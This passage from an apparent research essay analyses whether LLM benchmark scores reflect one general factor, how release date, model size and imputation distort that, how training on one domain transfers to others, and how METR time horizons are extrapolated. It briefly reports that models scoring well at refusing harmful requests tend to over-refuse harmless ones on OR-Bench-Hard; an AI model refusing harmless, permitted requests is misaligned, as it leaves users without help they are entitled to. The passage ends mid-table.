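*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports an exploratory factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of long documents and of tool use. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

| Benchmark | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.943 | 89% |
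| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 0.875 | 77% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.834 | 70% |
| Customer service with tools (τ-bench) | 0.818 | 67% |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.768 | 59% |

The remaining 11% to 41% is a mixture of noise and abilities specific to each test. If tool use were partly separate, the correlation between Terminal-Bench and τ-bench would be higher than the 0.68 implied by their loadings (0.834 × 0.818). The analysis found no such extra factor, but a factor that only two tests share is hard to detect. Only one test covered long documents, so the same check was not possible for them.

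None of the ten benchmarks tested vision, and the same researchers found a visual test that didn't follow the general pattern. They gave ten models 140 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing and eight possible answers. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% and GPT-5 solved 28%, while people average 81%. The models' scores on these puzzles had a correlation of 0.09 with their average on general benchmarks, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

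Kearns's 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts two of the earlier studies that seemed to disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found several factors, the first of which explained 33% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac, whose study covered 591 models according to Krakauer, found a general factor that explained 65.6%.

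The two percentages may conflict less than they appear to. When analysts extract several factors, they usually rotate them, redividing the same variance so that each factor matches a group of tests. In the example with maths and image tests, the first two components explain 75% and 15% of the variance. After rotation, a maths factor and an image factor explain 45% each. Researchers could therefore report either one dominant general factor or two equal factors from the same scores.

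The share of variance explained by the first component also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, that share is 60% with five tests and 51% with 40. This accounts for part of the difference between Epoch AI's "about half" and the higher figures from small sets of tests.

Benchmark scores do not always reduce to a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, so it used three. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Ability tests have no such built-in conflict, since a model can improve at maths without getting worse at coding.

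### Correlation caused by release dates

Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both grow with age. Different AI capabilities also rise together, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Eight invented models, four from 2024 and four from 2026, can illustrate this.

| Released | Tool-use score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 20 |
| 2024 | 20 | 40 |
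| 2024 | 40 | 20 |
| 2024 | 40 | 40 |
| 2026 | 60 | 60 |
| 2026 | 60 | 80 |
| 2026 | 80 | 60 |
| 2026 | 80 | 80 |

Within each year, a model that is good at tool use is no more likely than the others to be good at vision. Over the whole table, however, the two scores correlate at 0.8. The release date shifts both scores by 20 points either side of the average, and each separate ability shifts its own score by 10. The variances are therefore in a ratio of 4 to 1, and

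correlation = shared variance / total variance = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

In a component analysis, the first component would account for 90% of the variance. If the analyst first subtracts each year's average, the correlation falls to zero and the first component's share falls to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests. Comparing the original table with random data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the correlation is real and only its cause is in doubt.

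Krakauer made this correction for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing its effect reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The corrected scores still had an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, and all ten pairs of benchmarks correlated positively.

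So the shared trend inflated the general component but didn't create it. A model that scored higher than expected for its release date on one of these tests usually did so on the others. But all five benchmarks use text, and none tests tools, long documents or images, so the result may not hold for those axes.

The correction can also remove too much. If one real ability has grown over the years, most of the evidence for it is in the difference between old and new models, which the correction discards. The corrected figure shows only whether models from the same period differ in one general respect or in several.

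### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers were all scaling up similar models, then fell as they began to specialise. He split the models by release period and analysed four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

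The last row is based on four models, too few for a statistical test, and Krakauer calls it descriptive. Noise may also explain the decline more simply than specialisation does. As a benchmark saturates, noise makes up more of the remaining differences between models. Suppose that the variance due to ability falls from 9 to 1 while the variance due to noise stays at 1. Without any specialisation, the correlation between tests then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the first component's share of four tests falls from 92.5% to 62.5%, nearly the whole decline in the table.

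Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmark scores and found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. He concludes that models trade one ability for another, but the average correlation has to be close to −1/4 after this subtraction, whatever the benchmarks measure. The first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, so subtracting it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero, and a high one has to be offset by low ones.

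Competition maths (MATH) and graduate-level science were an exception, still correlating at 0.59, as were school maths (GSM8K) and short programming tasks, at 0.53. Each pair could reflect a separate ability, but the tests in each pair are also similar in difficulty. An easy test and a hard test can look partly separate even if both measure the same ability, as in this invented case.

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
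|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |
| 6 | 99% | 73% |

Scores on the easy test rise early and scores on the hard test rise late, so the percentages correlate at only 0.73, while the log-odds correlate at 1. Difficulty would also explain why the two maths benchmarks ended up in different pairs.

None of Krakauer's parallel analyses confirmed a second component. Those on the five benchmarks could not have, because the first component accounted for 4.5 of the 5 units of variance. That left 0.5 for all the other components combined, and a second component needed 1.48 to pass the test.

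### The effect of model size

Models released on the same day can differ greatly in size, and larger ones usually do better on most tests. Size can therefore create a general factor, as release date can. Analysts can correct for size only if they know it, so this research uses open models.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, ran confirmatory analyses on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six text benchmarks. They compared six possible structures. The misfit column shows how far each structure's implied correlations are from the observed ones, where 0 is a perfect match. The prediction column shows how often a structure ranks a correct answer above a wrong one on data it hasn't seen, where 0.5 is guessing.

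| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Separate but correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability that acts through the separate ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability alongside separate ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor, with the separate abilities correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

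Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model, which fits well, predicts well and is easy to interpret. A model with unrelated abilities fits the correlations worst, and a model with a single ability predicts less well than the bifactor model. But a model in which a general ability acts through the separate ones does almost as well, so the data barely distinguish it from the bifactor model.

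Benchmark names are also an imperfect guide to the separate abilities. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well, so some of what questions have in common is shared across benchmarks.

The general factor followed model size closely. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 1.05 units but changed most of the separate factors by less than 0.15. The exception was MMLU-Pro, a test that requires a lot of factual knowledge, whose own factor rose by 0.52. Developers can evidently use training to improve one ability without improving the rest. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following and 0.22 lower on the general factor.

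Kearns's thesis uses results from the same leaderboard and treats the dominant factor as a problem, because it seems to be a proxy for model size. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. The dominant factor then disappears. The statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar tasks better than observational scaling laws, which forecast scores from a few components of other scores.

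Whether to control for model size depends on how the analyst thinks size improves performance. If larger models do better because they have more of one general ability, controlling for size removes what the analyst wanted to measure. If size improves many unrelated abilities at once, the general factor only reflects size. Both explanations are consistent with larger models doing better at everything.

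Evidence that abilities respond to different inputs would support treating them as separate. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a model with four abilities and found that maths depended strongly on the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning was more closely linked to model size. However, the researchers tied each ability to a benchmark they had picked for being distinct, so the analysis assumed from the start that the abilities could differ.

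### Missing scores, related models and selected tests

Most tables of benchmark scores have large gaps. Burnham kept only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way can strengthen patterns already in the table. For example, if two tests correlate at 0.5 and half of the models lack a score on the second, filling those gaps with the best prediction from the first test raises the correlation to 0.63, because the filled-in scores depend only on the first test. With 80% of the scores missing, the correlation rises to 0.79. Similar models often come from the same developer, so filling gaps may also have made the Claude component more distinct.

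Leaving out models with incomplete results avoids having to fill in missing scores, but it shrinks the sample, from 39 models to 19 on Krakauer's five benchmarks. It also excludes many recent models, because developers stop reporting scores on older tests. Analysts should therefore report how many scores they filled in and repeat the calculation without those scores.

Related models make a sample look larger than it is. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so they share strengths and weaknesses. If n models come in families of m, and members of a family correlate at ρ, they carry about as much information as

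n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 4,000 models in families of 40 and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about 124. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model in part of their analysis, but many studies count every model as independent. The five Claude models at the top of Epoch AI's second component may likewise reflect one company's priorities, which would make them closer to one observation than to five.

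The choice of benchmarks can also distort the result. Burnham suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. This would favour tests that are only weakly related to general ability. A model two standard deviations above average in general ability has a 2.5% chance of scoring below average on a test that correlates at 0.7 with general ability, and about a 26% chance on a test that correlates at 0.3. If researchers publicised only the tests on which this model scored below average, they would pick the weakly related kind ten times as often, and abilities would look more separate than they are.

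Other choices raise the correlations, such as including benchmarks that cover many years of models. Epoch AI notes that this helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. If time horizons correlate more strongly with other tests than Fiction.liveBench does, the difference in release dates may be the only reason.

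### What a general factor can and cannot show

There is strong evidence for a general factor in the sense that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This pattern appears across different sets of models and ability tests, and Krakauer's correction for release date reduced it without removing it. A forecaster can use the pattern to rank existing models or roughly estimate a missing score. The evidence is strongest for text benchmarks, much more limited for vision, and almost absent for audio.

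But a general factor is a pattern in scores, and it can appear without a single ability behind it. Krakauer cites an argument the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and every test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6 (36 / 60). Factor analysis would find a general factor, although none of the skills is general.

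This partly fits both explanations. Training one skill would improve every test that uses it, which resembles the deep explanation, in which a single ability drives all the scores. But developers would still have to work on many skills separately, as in the contingent explanation.

Even after correcting for release date and model size, scores for separate abilities can correlate because developers also differ in money, staff and data. A company with a large budget can improve tool use, long context and vision through three unrelated projects. If differences in budget contribute a variance of 4 to each score and the separate abilities contribute 1, the scores correlate at 0.8, as in the release-date example. Outsiders don't know how much each company spends on each ability, so they can't correct for this.

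The smaller factors are just as ambiguous. The Claude component and the effect of instruction training are evidence against the extreme view that a developer can only improve everything at once. But they are compatible with both a large shared ability plus some specialised training and many separate abilities that most developers work on in similar proportions. A table of finished models can't distinguish these cases, because each model reflects all of its developer's choices together. Distinguishing them would require training a model on one ability, holding everything else fixed, and measuring the effect on the others.

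## Testing whether a gain on one axis carries over to another

Transfer is an improvement on one axis that comes from training aimed at another. Researchers measure it by testing a model on the other axes before and after training it on one, with everything else held fixed.

### The transfer ratio

One way to express the result is

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained axis / gain on the trained axis

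with both gains in log-odds. A ratio of 1 means that the untrained axis improved as much as the trained one, and 0 means it didn't improve. A negative ratio means that the training did harm, which researchers call negative transfer, or forgetting when the model loses an old skill.

Suppose a researcher trains a model on tool use, then tests it on new tool-use tasks and on questions about long documents. The researcher also trains a control model on neutral data, such as ordinary web pages, using the same amount of extra compute.

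| | Tool use | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% |
| Control | 45% | 55% |
| After tool-use training | 70% | 60% |

The model gained 1.25 on tool use and 0.41 on long documents over its earlier version, a ratio of 0.32. But the control model also improved. Relative to the control, the gains are 1.05 and 0.20, and the ratio falls to 0.20. Any extra training would have produced the rest of the apparent transfer.

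Small ratios are hard to measure. If the long-document test has 500 questions, the gain of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just below zero to 0.43. Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin. The researcher also needs to test the trained axis on new tasks, because memorising the training tasks would inflate the gain there and make transfer look smaller than it is.

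None of the studies below has quite this control, though one comes close.

### From coding to coding, and from office work to coding

The smallest transfer to test is from one set of tasks to another of the same kind. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts more likely. They then ran it once on each of six coding benchmarks. The table omits Terminal-Bench 4, a revision of Terminal-Bench 3.

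| Test | Before | After | Newer than the training tasks | Harness not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | No | No |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Yes | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | No | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Yes | No |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Yes | Yes |

The number of SWE-Marathon tasks solved rose from one to five out of 20, which means little alone. The improvement across the three newer sets of tasks combined is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). The gains probably came more from finishing the work than from new knowledge. The original model's typical failed attempt at a DeepSWE task still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

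Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a gain large enough to test for transfer. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the better of two trained versions raised the share of tasks solved by only 0.77 percentage points over the starting model, and the confidence interval included zero. A transfer ratio based on so small a gain on the trained tasks would be mostly noise.

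Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, tested transfer between less similar kinds of work. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, another open model, on 363 office tasks, such as those involving spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
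| New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 1.23 |
| Long tasks with many tools (Toolathlon) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 0.49 |
| Function calls (BFCL-V4) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 0.14 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 0.32 |

The transfer ratio from office work to software is about 0.26, which is the software gain (0.32) divided by the office gain (1.23). The software gain is fairly reliable, since the model newly solved 77 of the 731 tasks and stopped solving only about 35. The office gain was measured on just 40 tasks, of which the model solved four before training and 11 after, so the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

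Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks teach a model to stay on track, whatever the subject. The trained model's behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro fits this. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. But the model had learned to imitate 3,000 attempts by Kimi K2.6 before the reinforcement learning, and it may have picked up some of these habits there. Without a control, the experiment can't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning. It also had only one training run, and both teams work at Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if buyers believe that the data's effects carry over to other tasks.

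Training on office tasks raised one model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 5.8 points, and training on coding tasks raised another model's score by 4.7 points. The larger gain doesn't show that office tasks are better preparation for coding, because the models were different and the one trained on coding tasks started at 60%.

### Mathematics, code and conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the maths answers and a separate model to score the chat replies. They trained the others with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

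| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on chat | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Fine-tuning on maths | 65.8% | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning on chat | 46.2% | 64.6% | 2.6% |

After reinforcement learning on maths, log-odds rose by 0.45 in maths and 1.24 in code, a transfer ratio of 2.75. A ratio so far above 1 suggests that the training did something other than teach maths. The chat-trained model, which serves as a rough control, improved almost as much, scoring only 0.6 points lower than the maths-trained model in each subject.

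Reinforcement learning may have improved a general ability to reason or made the model more reliable at things it could already do. The study also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain in maths and code, which fits the second explanation. Better formatting explains little of the gain, at least in maths, where reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%.

Transfer to conversation was much weaker. Maths training improved the model's conversation less than half as much as chat training did. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, did no better than the maths-trained model (30.3%).

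Fine-tuning on the chat examples lowered the model's maths score by 25 points, and fine-tuning on the maths examples lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 43.4% to 10.1%.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar contrast in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained it only on maths problems, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. These are the transfer ratios from maths, calculated from their scores.

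| Untrained tasks | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| The same without the planning test | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 0.32 | −1.51 |

The planning test, ACPBench, distorts the first row. The original model scored 10.7% on it, and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%. A jump this large suggests that the original model wasn't answering in the required format. With that test excluded, fine-tuning on maths brought no average gain in other reasoning. It also sharply lowered scores elsewhere. For example, a score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, whereas with reinforcement learning it was 70.0%.

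ACPBench also shows why the scale used to measure gains matters. Huan and colleagues' transferability index divides the percentage increase in other scores by the percentage increase in maths scores. One fine-tuned model's rise from 10.7% to 69.3% on ACPBench counts as a 548% increase, so the model got an index of 741.5%, even though its scores fell on two of the four other reasoning tests.

Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how far each method moves a model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, while fine-tuning trains it to copy answers from another source. The change they measured in the model's internal activity was smallest after reinforcement learning. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, the change was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after fine-tuning. A difference that small can't explain why one model improved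 on those tasks and the other got much worse.

Gains from reinforcement learning can also fail to transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small DeepSeek model that could already reason at length, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, with 40,000 problems each. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own domain. Maths training helped with code, but neither maths nor code training helped with law, finance and medicine. The overall transfer ratio for maths training was −0.44, compared with −0.25 using a different learning algorithm and 0.16 using a different starting model. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at maths but worse at its own subjects, so its ratio would be meaningless.

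The starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Both Yin and colleagues and Huan and colleagues started with models trained only to predict text, and a first round of reinforcement learning may help such a model with almost everything. Later rounds may help with a narrower range of tasks. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened as training went on. If this holds for large models, the less favourable results are the better guide to frontier models, which have already had a great deal of this training.

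Some evidence suggests that gains do carry over. *ROSS* (2026) describes training an already trained Qwen model further on maths, using its own attempts. The model improved on every test outside maths, including code generation and instruction following.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent's skills might depend on the tools and messages it trained with. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in one text-based environment at a time, then tested them in four others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ratios are approximate because some environments give partial credit.

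| Trained in | Gain there (points) | Average gain elsewhere (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 | 0.39 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 47.3 | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 | −0.19 |

The averages don't show some large losses. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%, and training in SearchQA lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.6% to 16.8%.

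Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was far stronger. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. A benchmark that resembles the training environment can therefore make an agent look much more adaptable than it is.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that training in one environment mostly lowered success in others. In their main comparison, they trained the model in each of four environments and tested it in the other three, and success fell in all 12 cases. The direction of transfer varies even between the two environments that both studies used. Training in WebShop lowered ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8% in one of the Meta experiments, but raised it from 13.2% to 23.1% for a smaller Qwen model in the study by Xi and colleagues.

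Liu and colleagues found that the least harmful training environments, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory, gave the agent a lot of information at each step and required long plans. Realism didn't seem to matter. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the researchers increased the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read during training. After WebShop training with these distractions, the agent succeeded at 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before training.

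Supervised fine-tuning on a skill can protect it when the model is later trained on another, but skills left out of the fine-tuning may suffer more. Sokoban training cut WebShop success by 56%, but by only 11% if the model had first been fine-tuned on a mixture that included WebShop. The mixture didn't include Sokoban, and after the same fine-tuning, WebShop training cut Sokoban success by 36%. Without the fine-tuning, WebShop training had raised Sokoban success slightly.

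Similar losses may occur in released models. The drop in MRCR scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could be an example, but Anthropic changed too much between the two versions for outsiders to tell.

### Longer contexts and better reasoning

In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that handles longer contexts also reasons better about short questions. They made versions of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with different values of RoPE theta, a number that controls how the model represents each token's position. Raising it can extend the context length a model handles. They then fine-tuned each version on the same worked solutions to maths problems.

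| RoPE theta | Effective context length | MATH500 before fine-tuning | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9K | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| × 4 | 21K | 20.4% | 57.0% |
| × 16 | 32K | 17.3% | 59.4% |
| × 64 | 17K | 14.2% | 57.8% |

Before the fine-tuning, every increase in RoPE theta made the model worse at maths, so testing only at that stage would have suggested negative transfer. After the fine-tuning, the version with the longest effective context scored highest, 4.6 points above the original. The result also reversed on MMLU-STEM, a test with short questions, where the × 16 version scored 2.9 points below the original before fine-tuning and 3.2 points above it afterwards.

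The likely reason is that a short question can need a long answer. The worked solutions ran to as many as 16,000 tokens, more than the original model could handle well, so extending its context removed an obstacle to learning from them. This is a weaker kind of transfer than one based on a shared ability, and the gains should stop once the context is long enough. The results fit this explanation only loosely, since the × 64 version scored higher than the × 4 version even though its effective context was shorter. Phi-4, a larger model that already handled long inputs better, gained only 1.3 points.

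*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that long-context reasoning held steady or improved modestly after reinforcement learning aimed at building applications. This is better evidence that the training did not harm long-context reasoning than that gains carried over to it.

### Images and text

Training without pictures can raise scores on questions with pictures, as in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, probably because the questions also require reasoning.

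*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) takes the changes that reinforcement learning made to one model's weights and adds them to other models, which are then tested on visual reasoning. The changes had raised the first model's score on a maths test from 62.0% to 76.2%, and a much simplified version of them kept 97% of that gain. On MathVista, the simplified version beat the full one by 4.3 points when added to one of the other models and by 1.4 when added to another. Some of what the first model learned may therefore interfere in other models. These figures only compare the two versions, so they don't show how much either one improved on the models without any added changes.

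Training on images can seem to improve a model's reasoning about text when it hasn't. When tested on an image benchmark without the images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored much higher than the text-only model it was built from, but leaked test questions are a more likely cause than better reasoning about text.

Images and text can also compete for training time or the model's capacity. Suppose four models of the same size get the following training.

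| Text tokens | Image tokens | Score on text questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | None | 70% |
| 0.5 trillion | None | 65% |
| 0.5 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 66% |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 68% |

If a developer replaces half of the training text with images, the text score falls from 70% to 66%. The missing text causes this drop, because a model trained on half the text and no images scores even lower. The model in the last row was trained on as much text as the first model, plus images, and it scores two points lower than the first because images and text compete for its capacity.

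Testing one model size isn't enough for a forecast, because larger models have more capacity and the two-point drop might shrink or turn into a gain. A scaling law for mixed training describes how a model's loss (its prediction error, not its benchmark score) changes with model size and the amount of each kind of data. It can include a term for whether the two kinds help or hinder each other. Image training that starts from a finished language model needs separate measurements, because that model has already used its capacity for text.

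### What spending on training environments can show

People who expect narrow transfer point to developers' spending on specialised data. In his essay for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham argues that this heavy investment is stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than the pattern he found in Claude's scores. He means reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries, where a model might practise accounting or insurance work. If practice in one field improved all the others, developers would have less reason to pay for so many environments. On this view, models keep improving because developers keep adding more kinds of task to the training data.

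People who expect broad transfer can answer that a model's original training already gives it extensive knowledge of most fields. On this view, the model lacks the habit of applying that knowledge carefully through a long task, and practice in any demanding field can teach this. Ritchie and colleagues propose this account as a hypothesis. Burnham himself accepts that developers might be buying specialised environments even though reinforcement learning generalises very well.

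A calculation supports that reply. Suppose $10 million of coding environments raises coding by 1 unit of log-odds and accounting by 0.3, while $10 million of accounting environments raises accounting by 1. Raising accounting by 1 through coding environments would cost about $33 million, so a developer who wants an accounting product would buy the accounting environments, despite substantial transfer from coding. Specialised spending is therefore evidence against a transfer ratio close to 1, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is 0.3 or zero.

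Knowing how much each newly purchased environment adds would be more informative. If transfer is broad, a developer's twentieth environment should raise the score in its own field by less than the first did in its field, because training on the other 19 will already have raised that score. If transfer is narrow, the twentieth should add about as much as the first. Developers could check this in their own records, but outsiders can see at most how much data suppliers earn.

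### Testing something developers did not train for

Burnham's proposed test, an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, would not need those records. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to it, although its purpose was different. It looked for a speed-up on four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths tests) sped up, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, continued along a straight line.

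WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task. If so, the new training sped up progress mainly on the tasks developers targeted, as the narrow view predicts. But WeirdML scores kept rising at their old pace, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of transfer. WeirdML also has a weight of 0.26 in Burnham's general component, in the middle of the range for the leading benchmarks, so models that do well on other benchmarks tend to do well on it.

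The result is weak evidence for either side. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real speed-up. WeirdML is also a coding test, so it isn't very far from what developers train for. The three new benchmarks Mehta and colleagues used have the same limitation.

Researchers with an open model could test this more cleanly by setting aside several kinds of task at random, then training copies of the model on one, five or 20 of the remaining kinds, with the same total compute for each copy and for a control. If the gain on the tasks they set aside grew from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6 as the training became more varied, developers could expect each new field to need less training than the last. If it stayed near 0.1, they would have to keep training for each field separately. Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured gains in unfamiliar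 environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning in a single environment, so their results can't show whether more varied training increases the gain.

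## Extrapolating a trend on one axis

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a line to past results and extends it. The line predicts well only if whatever drove past growth continues, and a close fit to those results doesn't show that it will.

1. Choose the scale first, because a straight line in percentages and a straight line in log-odds cross the same threshold on different dates.
2. Keep only the record-setting models, meaning those that scored higher than every model before them. Developers also release small, cheap models, whose scores are no guide to the best that AI can do.
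3. Fit more than one curve, including one that speeds up.
4. Hold out the latest year. Fit each curve to the earlier results only, then compare its prediction with what happened.
5. State what must continue for the trend to hold, such as rising spending or demand for the ability.

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models favours lucky measurements. Suppose ten models all have a true time horizon of 60 minutes, and each estimate has a 95% margin of a factor of two in either direction, which has been usual for METR. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 100 minutes. If the errors stay the same size over time, luck raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. If they grow as models near the limit of the test, luck raises the latest records most, and progress looks faster than it is. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its trend analysis on the main numbered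 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records, and reached the same broad conclusions.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, or how much the model's log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6.

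For a model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which is a 23% chance. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes long.

Using a logistic curve is also a choice. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* mentions an alternative from the philosopher Toby Ord, which treats a long task as a chain of steps, all of which the model must complete. If every minute of work carries the same risk of failure, the chance of success halves with each further 60 minutes.

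| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 8% | Under 0.01% |

The two curves agree at one hour but differ enormously at 16 hours. To estimate the chance of success on tasks much longer than the horizon, a forecaster should therefore use results on such tasks, if any exist, rather than a curve.

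A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Several curves and a held-out year

Even forecasters who agree on exponential growth have to choose which years to fit. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times for both versions. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow at each rate from 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, to 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

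| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | Old, or old and new combined | 196 days | 32 months |
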